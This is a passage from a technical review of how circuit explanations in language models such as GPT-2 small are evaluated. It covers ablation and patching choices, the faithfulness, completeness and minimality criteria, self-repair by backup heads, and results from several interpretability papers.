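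Narrower interventions support more specific claims but require more computation. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers in sequence. A path can pass through or skip each one, which gives about 16.8 million paths even without dividing the attention layers into heads. Causal scrubbing, covered later, needs interventions on whole paths, which is one reason researchers can rarely run it in full on a large graph. The path patching that Wang and colleagues used is simpler, and Miller and colleagues class it as an edge intervention.

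The final test of the IOI circuit was even coarser. Wang and colleagues' explanation specifies which heads feed into which, but they tested the whole circuit by ablating nodes (the heads outside it). This left every connection among the circuit's 26 heads in place, including connections that aren't part of the explanation. A good score is therefore evidence for the list of heads, but little evidence about how they are connected.

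### Removing and restoring

Activation patching can run in either direction. A researcher can run the model on the original prompt, where it shows the behaviour, and replace some activations with values from a corrupted prompt, which is resample ablation. Or the researcher can run the model on the corrupted prompt, where the behaviour is absent, and insert values from the original prompt. In either direction, the researcher can patch the circuit or everything outside it, which gives four possible tests.

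| Starting run | Change | Expected result if the circuit is right | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ablate the circuit | Behaviour disappears | Necessity |
| Original prompt | Ablate everything outside the circuit | Behaviour survives | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted prompt | Restore the circuit | Behaviour returns | Sufficiency, with the rest of the model running |
| Corrupted prompt | Restore everything outside the circuit | Behaviour stays absent | Necessity |

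Ablating every edge outside the circuit in a working run is a stricter test of sufficiency than restoring the circuit's nodes in a corrupted run. The restored nodes' output also reaches parts of the model outside the circuit, which can process it and help produce the answer. Ablating the outside edges prevents this, because information about the original prompt can then reach the output only through the claimed edges. Successful restoration therefore shows that the circuit carries enough information to bring the behaviour back, but not that it can do the whole computation.

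Either result of a necessity test can be ambiguous. If the behaviour survives ablation of the circuit, the circuit may be irrelevant, the model may have a second route to the same behaviour, or other parts may have made up for the loss (self-repair). If ablating 26 heads together destroys the behaviour, at least one of them matters, but perhaps not all 26.

### Choosing prompts and a metric

The clearest published advice is to match the test to the claim. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges when researchers define a circuit as a set of edges, and ablating at particular token positions when they define it at those positions. They also ask researchers to describe the whole procedure and say exactly which task they expect the circuit to perform.

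Li and Janson note that two guides to activation patching, one by Zhang and Nanda and one by Heimersheim and Nanda, recommend pairs of prompts that differ only in the deciding words. The replacement values then fit with the values the model has kept, so later layers are less likely to receive contradictory inputs. This works well for "keys" and "key" but is much harder for broad behaviours such as giving polite answers, where no single word decides the outcome. Researchers also have to invent a new kind of pair for every task. Another drawback is that the corrupted prompt resembles the original and so still carries information about it.

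Researchers need to choose the metric and the replacement together. In the "keys" example, the researcher measured only the logit of "are". Suppose the head also adds 4 to the logit of "is" after "keys" and 6 after "key", the reverse of its pattern for "are". After "keys", the head contributes 2 to the logit difference between "are" and "is". Zero ablation and mean ablation both bring that contribution to zero, an effect of 2. Resampling from the prompt with "key" brings it to −2, an effect of 4. Zero ablation had by far the largest effect on the logit of "are", but resampling has the largest effect on the logit difference, because it inserts the singular signal as well as deleting the plural one.

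Probability can hide large effects when a model is confident. If the model is choosing between two tokens, a fall in the logit difference from 8 to 5 lowers the probability of the right one only from 99.97% to 99.3%. Accuracy hides even more, since it changes only when the wrong answer overtakes the right one. The KL divergence, another common metric, measures how far apart two whole probability distributions are. It picks up changes that affect both candidate answers equally, which the logit difference misses, but it also counts changes that have nothing to do with the task.

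### How much the score can move

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven published circuit studies and identified six choices that vary between them. No two studies made all six choices the same way. The table shows the options and which ones Wang and colleagues chose when testing the IOI circuit and Conmy and colleagues chose for ACDC.

| Choice | Options | IOI circuit | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons, features | Heads | Heads and MLP layers |
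| Type of component | Node, edge, path | Node | Edge |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample, noise | Mean | Resample |
| Token positions | All, or specific ones | Specific | All |
| Direction | Ablate or restore | Ablate | Ablate |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Outside | Outside |

Miller and colleagues then retested three published circuits while varying some of these choices. For the IOI circuit, they used Wang and colleagues' measure of faithfulness, the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains when only the circuit is intact. The original figure was 87%. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. When they ablated edges at the specified token positions, the closest match to the claims in the IOI explanation, the median was well over 100%, meaning the isolated circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full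 model does. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every position also lowered the scores.

Some of the variation came from details that few readers would check. The score rose with the number of three-name prompts used to compute the average, and it was higher for prompts that mention the repeated name first. It also depends on whether one averages before or after taking percentages. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. Suppose there are two prompts, with logit differences of 4 and 0.5 in the full model and 3 and 1.5 in the circuit. The averages are identical, so the circuit scores 100%. If one takes the percentages first, they are 75% and 300%, and their average is 187.5%. Miller and colleagues found that taking the percentages first also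 gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

The score also varied widely between prompts, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. These extreme values are less concerning than the spread among ordinary prompts, because the percentage becomes very large whenever the full model's own logit difference is close to zero. The middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so the average can be near 100% even when the circuit does much better or much worse than the model on many prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

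The second circuit completes Python docstrings in a four-layer model with attention but no MLP layers. In Miller and colleagues' edge-ablation tests, it scored much better with mean ablation than with resampling. Limiting the circuit to the token positions that its discoverers had specified lowered the score, which suggests that the heads also matter at other positions. A later paper, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also found that this circuit does badly under edge resampling. The circuit gave the full model's answer on only 34% of new prompts, compared with 99% for the IOI circuit.

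The third circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model reduced accuracy to about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. Resampling reduced it to 0%, because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the inserted values pointed to that sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, far below its score under mean ablation. The original study aimed to find where the model looks up the fact and never claimed to have found the full circuit, so this result does not refute it.

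Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines a best circuit only together with an ablation and a metric. That seems right, so a figure such as "87% faithful" can't be compared between papers that use different ablations or metrics. Some choices are still better than others. If a researcher states the question precisely enough, including which information the ablation should leave in place, most of the choices follow from it.

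### The case for optimal ablation

Li and Janson think there is a natural way to choose the replacement value. They start by asking how well the model could have done without a given component. An ablation can do harm by deleting information that the component normally supplies. It can also do harm by inserting false or contradictory information, such as the wrong sport, which they call spoofing. Only deletion reflects the component's importance, so a good ablation should cause as little spoofing as possible.

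Their method replaces the component's output with one constant vector a*, the same for every prompt, chosen as follows:

a* = the a that minimises the average over prompts x of L(model on x with the component set to a, full model on x)

L measures the mismatch between the two outputs, for example as a KL divergence, and a* is the constant with the lowest loss. There is no exact formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent. No other total ablation can give a lower loss than a*. If the replacement is random but independent of the prompt, its average loss is a weighted average of the losses of individual constants, which cannot be lower than the lowest of those losses.

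Optimal ablation did much less damage than other total ablations when Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, it did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling from a random prompt. On their account, most of the effect that researchers attribute to a component under those methods comes from spoofing. But optimal ablation did 88.9% as much damage as resampling from a matched prompt, and the two methods ranked the components in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.907). Optimal ablation therefore changes little for single components when good matched prompts exist, and its main advantage is that it also works without them.

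For whole circuits of 1,000 edges on the IOI task, the lowest loss Li and Janson reached with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with matched prompts, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with random resampling. The hand-traced IOI circuit also compared better with circuits found by search. Under the other methods, a search found smaller circuits whose loss was 84% to 85% lower than that of the hand-traced one. Under optimal ablation, the loss of the best circuit of the same size was only 29% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, since careful manual work had arguably identified the important parts. But a faithfulness test is supposed to help settle whether the hand-traced circuit is right, so the circuit's good score can't also serve as evidence for the test.

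The choice of replacement affects restoration experiments too. Li and Janson repeated Meng and colleagues' study of factual recall in GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and removed the subject of each prompt with either noise or an optimal constant. With noise, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability of the right answer. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0% with noise but only 1.7% with the constant. Factual recall therefore looked more evenly spread across the layers with noise.

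Optimal ablation has limits, some of which Li and Janson acknowledge. Some components may always convey something definite, in which case no constant is neutral. The optimal constant also depends on the set of prompts, as a mean does, and it preserves whatever the prompts have in common. ACDC cannot use the method efficiently because the best constants change with every candidate circuit, so it would have to refit them each time it removes an edge.

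A more basic problem is that tuning the constants can help the circuit. In a test of sufficiency, Li and Janson fit a constant for each node of the model, which adds up to many thousands of adjustable numbers. The constants can't respond to the individual prompt, but they can push the model towards the task in general, for example by raising the scores of all names. A low loss therefore shows that the circuit can do the task in a favourable setting, which may differ from the one it normally runs in. Li and Janson accept that their method may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, but consider this unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. Tsui and colleagues found 14 different sets of components for a single subject, which makes this argument less reassuring.

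### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

If the ablation affects only the size of the score, researchers could still use the score to choose the best of several circuits, as long as they tested them all the same way. Geng and colleagues examined whether this is safe by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would normally do better just by keeping more of the model. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, mainly by KL divergence, and its behaviour on 100 others. On most tasks, the behaviour score was the percentage of prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, including its mistakes. On Greater-Than, where GPT-2 small completes a range of years such as "from 1812 to 18", it was the percentage of valid completions. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the lower behaviour score had the higher faithfulness.

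The experiments covered four published circuits, for IOI, Greater-Than, docstrings and acronyms, and ten small models from a benchmark called InterpBench, whose mechanisms are known in advance. Geng and colleagues made variants of each circuit by swapping some of its parts for the same number of parts from outside. Resampling misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of variants of the published circuits. On Greater-Than, replacing the excluded signals with zeros raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is no better than chance, since a score unrelated to behaviour would misrank about half of all pairs. The circuits that zero ablation wrongly favoured gave, on average, 25.5 percentage points fewer valid completions than the circuits it ranked below them.

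No single type of replacement did worst in every test. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with its variants, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the pairs, while zero ablation misranked only 3.9%.

Variants made by random swaps may not resemble the circuits researchers have to choose between. Geng and colleagues therefore also ran four automatic methods: ACDC, edge attribution patching (EAP), its refinement EAP-IG, and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over the edges. They ran each method 30 times on every task. These are the misranking rates, using resampling, for pairs of circuits found by the same method on the four tasks with published circuits.

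| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss of behaviour in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |

Changing the metric did not help. For all four methods combined, the rate was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with probability difference. Changing the replacement made the rate worse, at 27.6% with mean ablation and 41.2% with zero ablation.

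The losses in the table are small. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point corresponds to one prompt, so the typical misranked pair differs by only one or two prompts. Some such reversals are bound to happen when the faithfulness and behaviour scores come from different samples of prompts. For most pairs of discovered circuits, choosing the wrong one would lower the behaviour score only slightly. Larger differences occur among the variants made by swapping parts of the published circuits, where 333 of the 2,879 pairs misranked under resampling differed by at least five points.

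The held-out behaviour score is also an ablation test. To measure a circuit's output, Geng and colleagues have to isolate the circuit from the rest of the model, which they do by resampling, so "worse behaviour" means worse behaviour under resampling. The jump to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits very differently, but it doesn't by itself show which ranking is closer to how the model works in a normal run.

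The InterpBench models provide better evidence on that point, because their mechanisms are known without any ablation. In one of them, zero ablation misranked 71.7% of the comparisons between the known mechanism and its altered versions. In those pairs, the circuit with the higher score did 61 points worse on average. The known mechanism gave the full model's answer almost every time, so the circuits that did worse must have been the altered versions, which zero ablation had scored above the true one. This is a good reason not to rely on zero ablation alone to choose between circuits.

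Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still receive inputs from outside it, and when an ablation replaces those inputs, the parts compute under conditions that don't occur in the full model. A circuit can therefore score highly because it works well with the replacement inputs. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that differed by at least half a point and were misranked on both sets of prompts. They restored the full model's signal for the same prompt on some of the excluded connections, trying up to 50 random selections of connections for each pair. They counted a success if any selection put the better circuit ahead on the first set of prompts and again on the second. This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings. In 60 cases, one of the smallest selections was enough, and the median one restored 17 connections into a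 single component.

This is good evidence that the rankings depend on the replaced signals, sometimes on very few of them, but weaker evidence that distortion caused the errors. With 50 attempts for each pair, some reversals would probably occur whatever the cause, and the same search might overturn correct rankings just as easily. Running it on correctly ranked pairs would show whether restoration favours the better circuit or reverses rankings regardless of which circuit is better. Half of the selected pairs also came from tests that used resampling. For those pairs, the replaced signals had affected both the behaviour score and the faithfulness score, so distortion alone doesn't explain why the two disagree. Geng and colleagues say that their behaviour score cannot establish whether a circuit is the real mechanism, and that nobody yet knows how to isolate a circuit without disturbing it.

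### When the choice makes no difference

Different ablations sometimes give the same result. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave the open model Gemma-2 9B a list of sums that were all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by a new sum to complete. After 16 such examples, the model followed the pattern 86% of the time. They had used path patching to find six heads that seemed to supply the extra 1. They replaced these heads' outputs with values from a matching prompt with correct sums, then with zeros, and then with an average over 100 prompts with correct sums. With each replacement, the model gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time. In the matching-prompt experiment, ablating six randomly chosen heads instead had little effect.

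This is strong evidence that the six heads are necessary. If spoofing had caused the damage, three such different replacements would be unlikely to all produce perfect ordinary addition. But the test conditions also made matching results more likely. Ye and colleagues changed only 6 of the model's 672 heads, so the rest of the model ran almost normally, while the tests by Miller and colleagues and by Geng and colleagues replaced nearly everything outside a circuit. None of the three replacements contains an instruction to add 1, so all three remove that instruction. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, and scores of exactly 0% and 100% would hide smaller differences between the replacements.

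The evidence that the heads are sufficient is less impressive. Ye and colleagues' full circuit has 18 heads, including these six. They measured the logit of the ordinary answer minus the logit of the off-by-one answer, which averaged 7.17 on prompts with correct sums and −1.26 on prompts with off-by-one sums. With only the circuit intact, the off-by-one prompts gave 0.56. The circuit therefore covered 6.61 of the 8.43 between the two full-model values, which Ye and colleagues report as recovering 78.4% of the model's performance. But 0.56 is positive, so on average the isolated circuit gives the ordinary answer a higher score than the off-by-one answer. Adding six more heads raised the recovery to 89%, which by the same arithmetic corresponds to a difference of about −0.3, so the off-by-one answer then scores slightly higher on average.

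## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Running a circuit alone and comparing it with the full model tests only part of what a circuit explanation claims. Wang and colleagues therefore set three criteria for the IOI circuit. A circuit should do the task about as well as the full model (faithfulness), contain every part that the model uses for the task (completeness), and contain no irrelevant parts (minimality). Later papers have adopted, criticised and sometimes redefined these criteria.

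### Faithfulness

All three criteria rest on one measurement. Write M for the full model, C for a circuit, and F(C) for the average logit difference when only C is intact. In the IOI study, this meant mean-ablating every head outside C. The faithfulness gap is

|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap for the 26-head circuit was 0.46. F(M) is 3.56, so the circuit alone reaches about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's logit difference.

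Later papers often rescale the score so that they can compare tasks with different metrics. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use

normalised faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score, b is the full model's score on normal prompts and b′ is its score on corrupted prompts. A circuit that matches the model scores 1, and one that does no better than the model on corrupted prompts scores 0.

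This ratio depends on what the corrupted prompts make the model do. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues changed the second "John" to a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. So b′ is near zero, and the ratio is close to Wang and colleagues' percentage. But if "The keys on the cabinet" becomes "The key on the cabinet", the model switches from "are" to "is". If b is 4 and b′ is −4, a circuit with no preference between the two scores 50%. This is also how the off-by-one addition circuit described earlier could recover 78.4% of the model's performance and still prefer the ordinary answer.

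The choice of baseline can even change which of two results looks better. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested a set of 79 heads on prompts that teach a model new labels by example. With symbols as labels, the margin in favour of the right label fell by 0.28 from the full model's 0.55, so the circuit kept 49% of it. With rare labels, the margin fell by 0.47 from 1.14, so the circuit kept 59%. But ablating all the heads lowered the margins by 0.69 and 0.95, and measured against those losses, the circuit preserved 59% with symbols and 51% with rare labels. The test was also mild, because it ablated heads only at the final query and left earlier positions intact.

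### Completeness

An explanation can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate routes to an answer, C1 and C2, and the logit difference is 4 if at least one route is intact and 0 if neither is. An explanation that names only C1 has a faithfulness gap of zero, but an engineer who disabled C1 to stop the behaviour would see no change, because C2 still produces the answer.

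Wang and colleagues' remedy is to damage the circuit and the model in the same way and check that they still agree. For a set K of parts taken from the circuit, the incompleteness score is

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

where C \ K is the circuit without K and M \ K is the model without K. A complete circuit has a low score for every possible K. C1 fails when K is C1 itself: the circuit is now empty and scores 0, while the model still has C2 and scores 4. A circuit containing both routes passes for every K.

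Checking every subset is impractical because 26 heads have about 67 million of them. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, then whole classes of heads, and found only small scores. They also ran a greedy search, which builds K one head at a time to make the score large. It found sets with scores of up to 3.09, meaning that with the same few heads missing, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 87% of the full logit difference. The faithfulness result is also 87%, but the match is a coincidence, and here a high percentage indicates failure. The true maximum could be higher, since a greedy search may miss the worst set.

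One of these sets contained two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. Because the sets mixed classes of head, Wang and colleagues could not tell what the circuit was missing. They correctly conclude that the circuit fails the hardest tests, but nobody knows what score a correct circuit of this size would get in such a search.

### Minimality

In the two-route model, removing any single part has no effect, because the other route still works. A test that removed one part at a time would call every part unnecessary. Wang and colleagues therefore allow the researcher to remove some other set K first. The minimality score of a part v is

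|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

and a circuit is minimal if every part has a high score for at least one K. For a part of C1, let K be C2. Only C1 remains, with a logit difference of 4, and removing the part lowers it to 0.

Every head in the IOI circuit had a score of at least 1% of the full model's logit difference.

| Head (v) | Removed first (K) | Logit difference before removing v | After | Score as a share of 3.56 |
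|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, Duplicate Token | The other two Duplicate Token Heads | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 8.10, S-Inhibition | The other three S-Inhibition Heads | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 9.9, Name Mover | Nothing | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 9.6, Name Mover | The other two Name Movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 11.9, Backup Name Mover | All other Name Movers, backups and Negative Name Movers | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

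Removing head 9.6 improved the circuit's performance on the task. The minimality formula takes the absolute value of the change, so this improvement still counts as evidence that the circuit needs the head. That would make sense for a Negative Name Mover, whose proposed role is to lower the score, but the proposed role of 9.6 is to raise it.

The row for head 9.9 also lists 2.62 for the circuit with nothing removed, but a faithfulness gap of 0.46 implies 3.10. The difference is larger than the minimality scores of 15 of the 26 heads. If it reflects variation between runs, a score of 1% means very little.

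The criterion is lenient, because a head passes if it matters in at least one damaged version of the circuit. Head 11.9, for example, changed the logit difference by 0.04 in a circuit that had already lost nearly all its ability to do the task.

### A smaller circuit with a smaller gap

Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a naive one of 13 heads. The naive circuit has the Name Movers, S-Inhibition Heads and Previous Token Heads, plus two Induction Heads and two Duplicate Token Heads, but no Backup or Negative Name Movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so a researcher who chose by faithfulness alone would prefer it to the 26-head circuit.

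In the simpler completeness tests, the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. The full model did much better than the naive circuit after these removals, because it had spare heads that the naive circuit lacked. But the greedy search found similarly large incompleteness scores for the naive circuit and the larger one. The larger circuit is therefore more complete under the simpler tests, but not under the worst removals the researchers could find.

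"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a prediction from its explanation. If GPT-2 small picks out the right name because the other one occurs twice, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was inserted between the two clauses to repeat the right name, the wrong name had the higher logit on 23.4% of prompts, and the average logit difference fell to 1.23. In a control, the extra sentence mentioned the name that was already repeated, and the error rate was only 0.4%, so the longer prompt alone did not cause the errors.

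This is good evidence that repetition matters, but any circuit that detects repetition would predict the same result. The proposed algorithm also predicts more errors than the researchers saw. If the model discarded both names, it should be wrong about half the time, yet it still scored the right name higher on more than three quarters of the prompts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit, and that the S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their analysis doesn't cover. They say there are several things they don't understand, including the MLP layers, layer normalisation and the attention patterns of the S-Inhibition Heads.

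### Backup heads and self-repair

The completeness problem occurs in real models. To check whether they had missed any Name Movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their path patching on the ablated model and found that heads that previously had little effect now had the largest direct effects on the logits. One Negative Name Mover, 10.7, had switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it.

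They selected eight heads that had an effect above 2% and did not belong to another class, and named them Backup Name Mover Heads. Before the ablation, four behave much like Name Movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the repeated name.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same effect. Removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise compensated for the removal, they removed the Name Movers and held the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups accounts for part of the repair.

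Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They ablated whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts and measured the logit of the model's preferred answer. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in this logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit but lowered it less after the ablation.

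The effect also appears when a single head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested several families of models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Average self-repair was positive for many late heads, but the amount varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the lost direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

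Part of this repair involves no replacement at all. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for roughly 30%, but they describe that figure in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. They treat it only as a rough indication.

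Another part comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons that did this varied with the prompt.

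The IOI backups seem to be a case of real replacement, because they kept about 80% of the growth in their importance when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed. Rushing and Nanda speculate that models have such heads because several heads can do the same job, and the first one to do it also removes the signal that would trigger the others. Backup Name Movers do move names in other kinds of text, and they start doing so on IOI prompts when given the input that the Name Movers normally get. Rushing and Nanda also note that Induction Heads and Previous Token Heads don't appear to have backups of this kind.

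### What a null result shows

If a researcher ablates a head and the logit difference stays at 3.5, the rest of the model can produce the behaviour without that head's normal output, at least on these prompts and with this replacement value. The head may still contribute substantially in the normal run, because a second route, a backup or the normalisation can compensate for its loss.

The researcher can easily check some of these possibilities by reading the head's direct contribution from the normal run, or by ablating the head while holding all later parts at their normal outputs. If the head contributed 1.2 but the total did not change when it was ablated with later parts free to respond, those parts must have changed their outputs. These checks miss indirect effects, so the researcher also needs to restore or ablate the paths through later heads.

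Researchers disagree about how much self-repair undermines circuit research. Rushing and Nanda are fairly unconcerned about circuit searches, which only have to determine whether a head belongs in the circuit. They argue that the important heads should still stand out, because self-repair is usually partial and a few heads matter far more than the rest. They worry more about borderline heads and narrow tasks. McGrath and colleagues are more concerned, because the most important parts may also have the best backups, and ranking parts by ablation effect would then underrate them. IOI supports McGrath and colleagues' view, since ablating all three Name Movers did very little damage.

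A backup that does nothing in the normal run is even harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a part that never matters, in which case no score calculated for single parts of the intact model can distinguish the two.

They therefore remove a known set of parts S first, and compare

effect of removing u after removing S − effect of removing u from the intact model

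for every other head u. A backup's effect grows when S is gone, while the effect of an irrelevant head stays near zero. With the three Name Movers as S, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

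Gong and colleagues then tested whether the top eight heads make a circuit more complete. They measured how much the circuit's logit difference changes when it loses the Name Movers, and compared this with the change in the full model. For a circuit without backups, the two changes differed by 0.47. Adding the eight selected heads reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50.

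Another test is less convincing. The paper compared the damage from removing the Name Movers and the eight selected heads with the damage from removing the Name Movers and the known backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart, which the paper calls a close match, but with eight random heads in place of the selected ones, the gap was 1.24. The method also needs a researcher to supply S, so it can complete a circuit only around parts that someone has already found.

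Whether a circuit should include dormant backups depends on what the explanation is for. An account of how GPT-2 small normally completes these sentences can leave them out, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour, or predict what happens after part of the model fails, needs to know about them.

### Where the formulas go wrong

Niels and Iván, who took part in the MATS research training programme in winter 2023–24, built small examples in which the formulas give results that conflict with the ideas behind them. In one, part A does the whole task, and two other parts always output +1 and −1, which cancel. The circuit with A and the +1 part performs badly because zero ablation has removed the −1. This circuit therefore counts as incomplete, but deleting the +1 part makes it complete.

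This happens because K can be empty, in which case the incompleteness score equals the faithfulness gap. Every unfaithful circuit is therefore also incomplete, whether it has too few parts or too many. Gong and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it compares how much each system changes rather than its final result.

The full set of three parts counts as minimal because removing any one of them changes the score, but A alone does the task equally well. If the researcher treats the parts that output +1 and −1 as one component, the same circuit is no longer minimal, because removing that component does nothing. Whether a circuit counts as minimal therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides it. Niels and Iván recommend testing sets of parts as well as single ones, which again requires an exponential search. Mean ablation would rule out this particular example because it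 leaves constant outputs unchanged, but they point out that the problem returns if the outputs vary slightly.

The faithfulness gap also compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, as in the earlier example with two prompts. Taking the absolute difference for each prompt before averaging would prevent this cancellation. The incompleteness score needs the same correction because it also subtracts one average from another.

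None of the criteria has a natural cut-off. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. The IOI circuit would pass at 87%, but the method gives no reason to choose 85% over 90%. A minimum score also doesn't exclude circuits that outperform the model. In the in-context learning study, a larger set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, so it would pass any minimum even though its performance doesn't match the model's.

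Comparisons with other circuits are more informative than a fixed threshold. In that study, random sets of about 79 heads did almost as badly as no heads, so size alone probably doesn't explain the circuit's partial success. For minimality, a useful comparison would be the score of an arbitrary head outside the circuit. If such heads also reach 1%, a 1% threshold doesn't distinguish the circuit's heads from others. Statistical versions of the criteria, covered later, build on this kind of comparison.

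### A cheaper test of completeness

Many recent papers avoid the search over subsets by redefining completeness. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check that the behaviour fails. In Wang and colleagues' formula, this is the single case where K is the entire circuit. This test detects the missing route in the OR example, because the model still works without C1.

Most published circuits easily pass the removal test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 0.0% in 69 of 75 cases, and to 0.44% in the other six. But a very incomplete circuit can also pass. In GPT-2 small, ablating the first MLP layer alone reverses the sign of the IOI logit difference, so a circuit containing only that layer would count as complete. Passing the test therefore shows that a circuit contains something necessary.

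Testing how well a model performs with only the parts outside a circuit intact may also fail to separate good circuits from bad ones. In *Query Circuits* (2025), these remainders did badly for every discovery method, even though the circuits themselves differed in faithfulness. The paper explains that a circuit and its remainder can both fail, since splitting a mechanism in two may leave neither half working.

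### AND, OR and ADDER relations

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use the definition that takes less computation and work out which connections each criterion requires. They classify a component's incoming connections by how their effects combine. AND and OR relations work like the gates described earlier, and in an ADDER relation each input contributes a share of the effect.

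The smallest faithful circuit has every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR relation, since one is enough to keep the component working. A search for this circuit will therefore tend to discard alternative routes. The smallest circuit whose removal stops the behaviour has every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND relation, since cutting one is enough to stop the component, so a search for it will discard necessary inputs.

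Ablating connections in a working run finds the AND and ADDER relations, and restoring connections in a corrupted run finds the OR and ADDER relations. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches. They classify connections that only the first search finds as AND, those that only the second finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER.

They checked these labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by cutting one or two connections into the same component. For AND relations, cutting two did about as much damage as cutting one. For OR relations, cutting one did little. For ADDER relations, cutting two did clearly more damage than cutting one. This check is useful because the labels are based on single interventions, and the effect of cutting two connections together does not follow automatically from those.

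The labels still depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the first search keeps many more than the second, some ADDER connections will appear in only one result and look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues have both searches keep about the same number, which reduced such errors in their tests, but a real model may not have equal numbers of AND and OR connections. The scheme also treats each part as either on or off, while real activations vary continuously. A dormant backup is not quite an OR input, because it contributes nothing until another part fails.

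### EAP-IG and overlap with known circuits

Chen and colleagues conclude that methods based on gradients cannot find OR connections by ablation-style scoring. One of these, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores a connection from component u to component v as

(z′ − z) · gradient of the loss with respect to v's input

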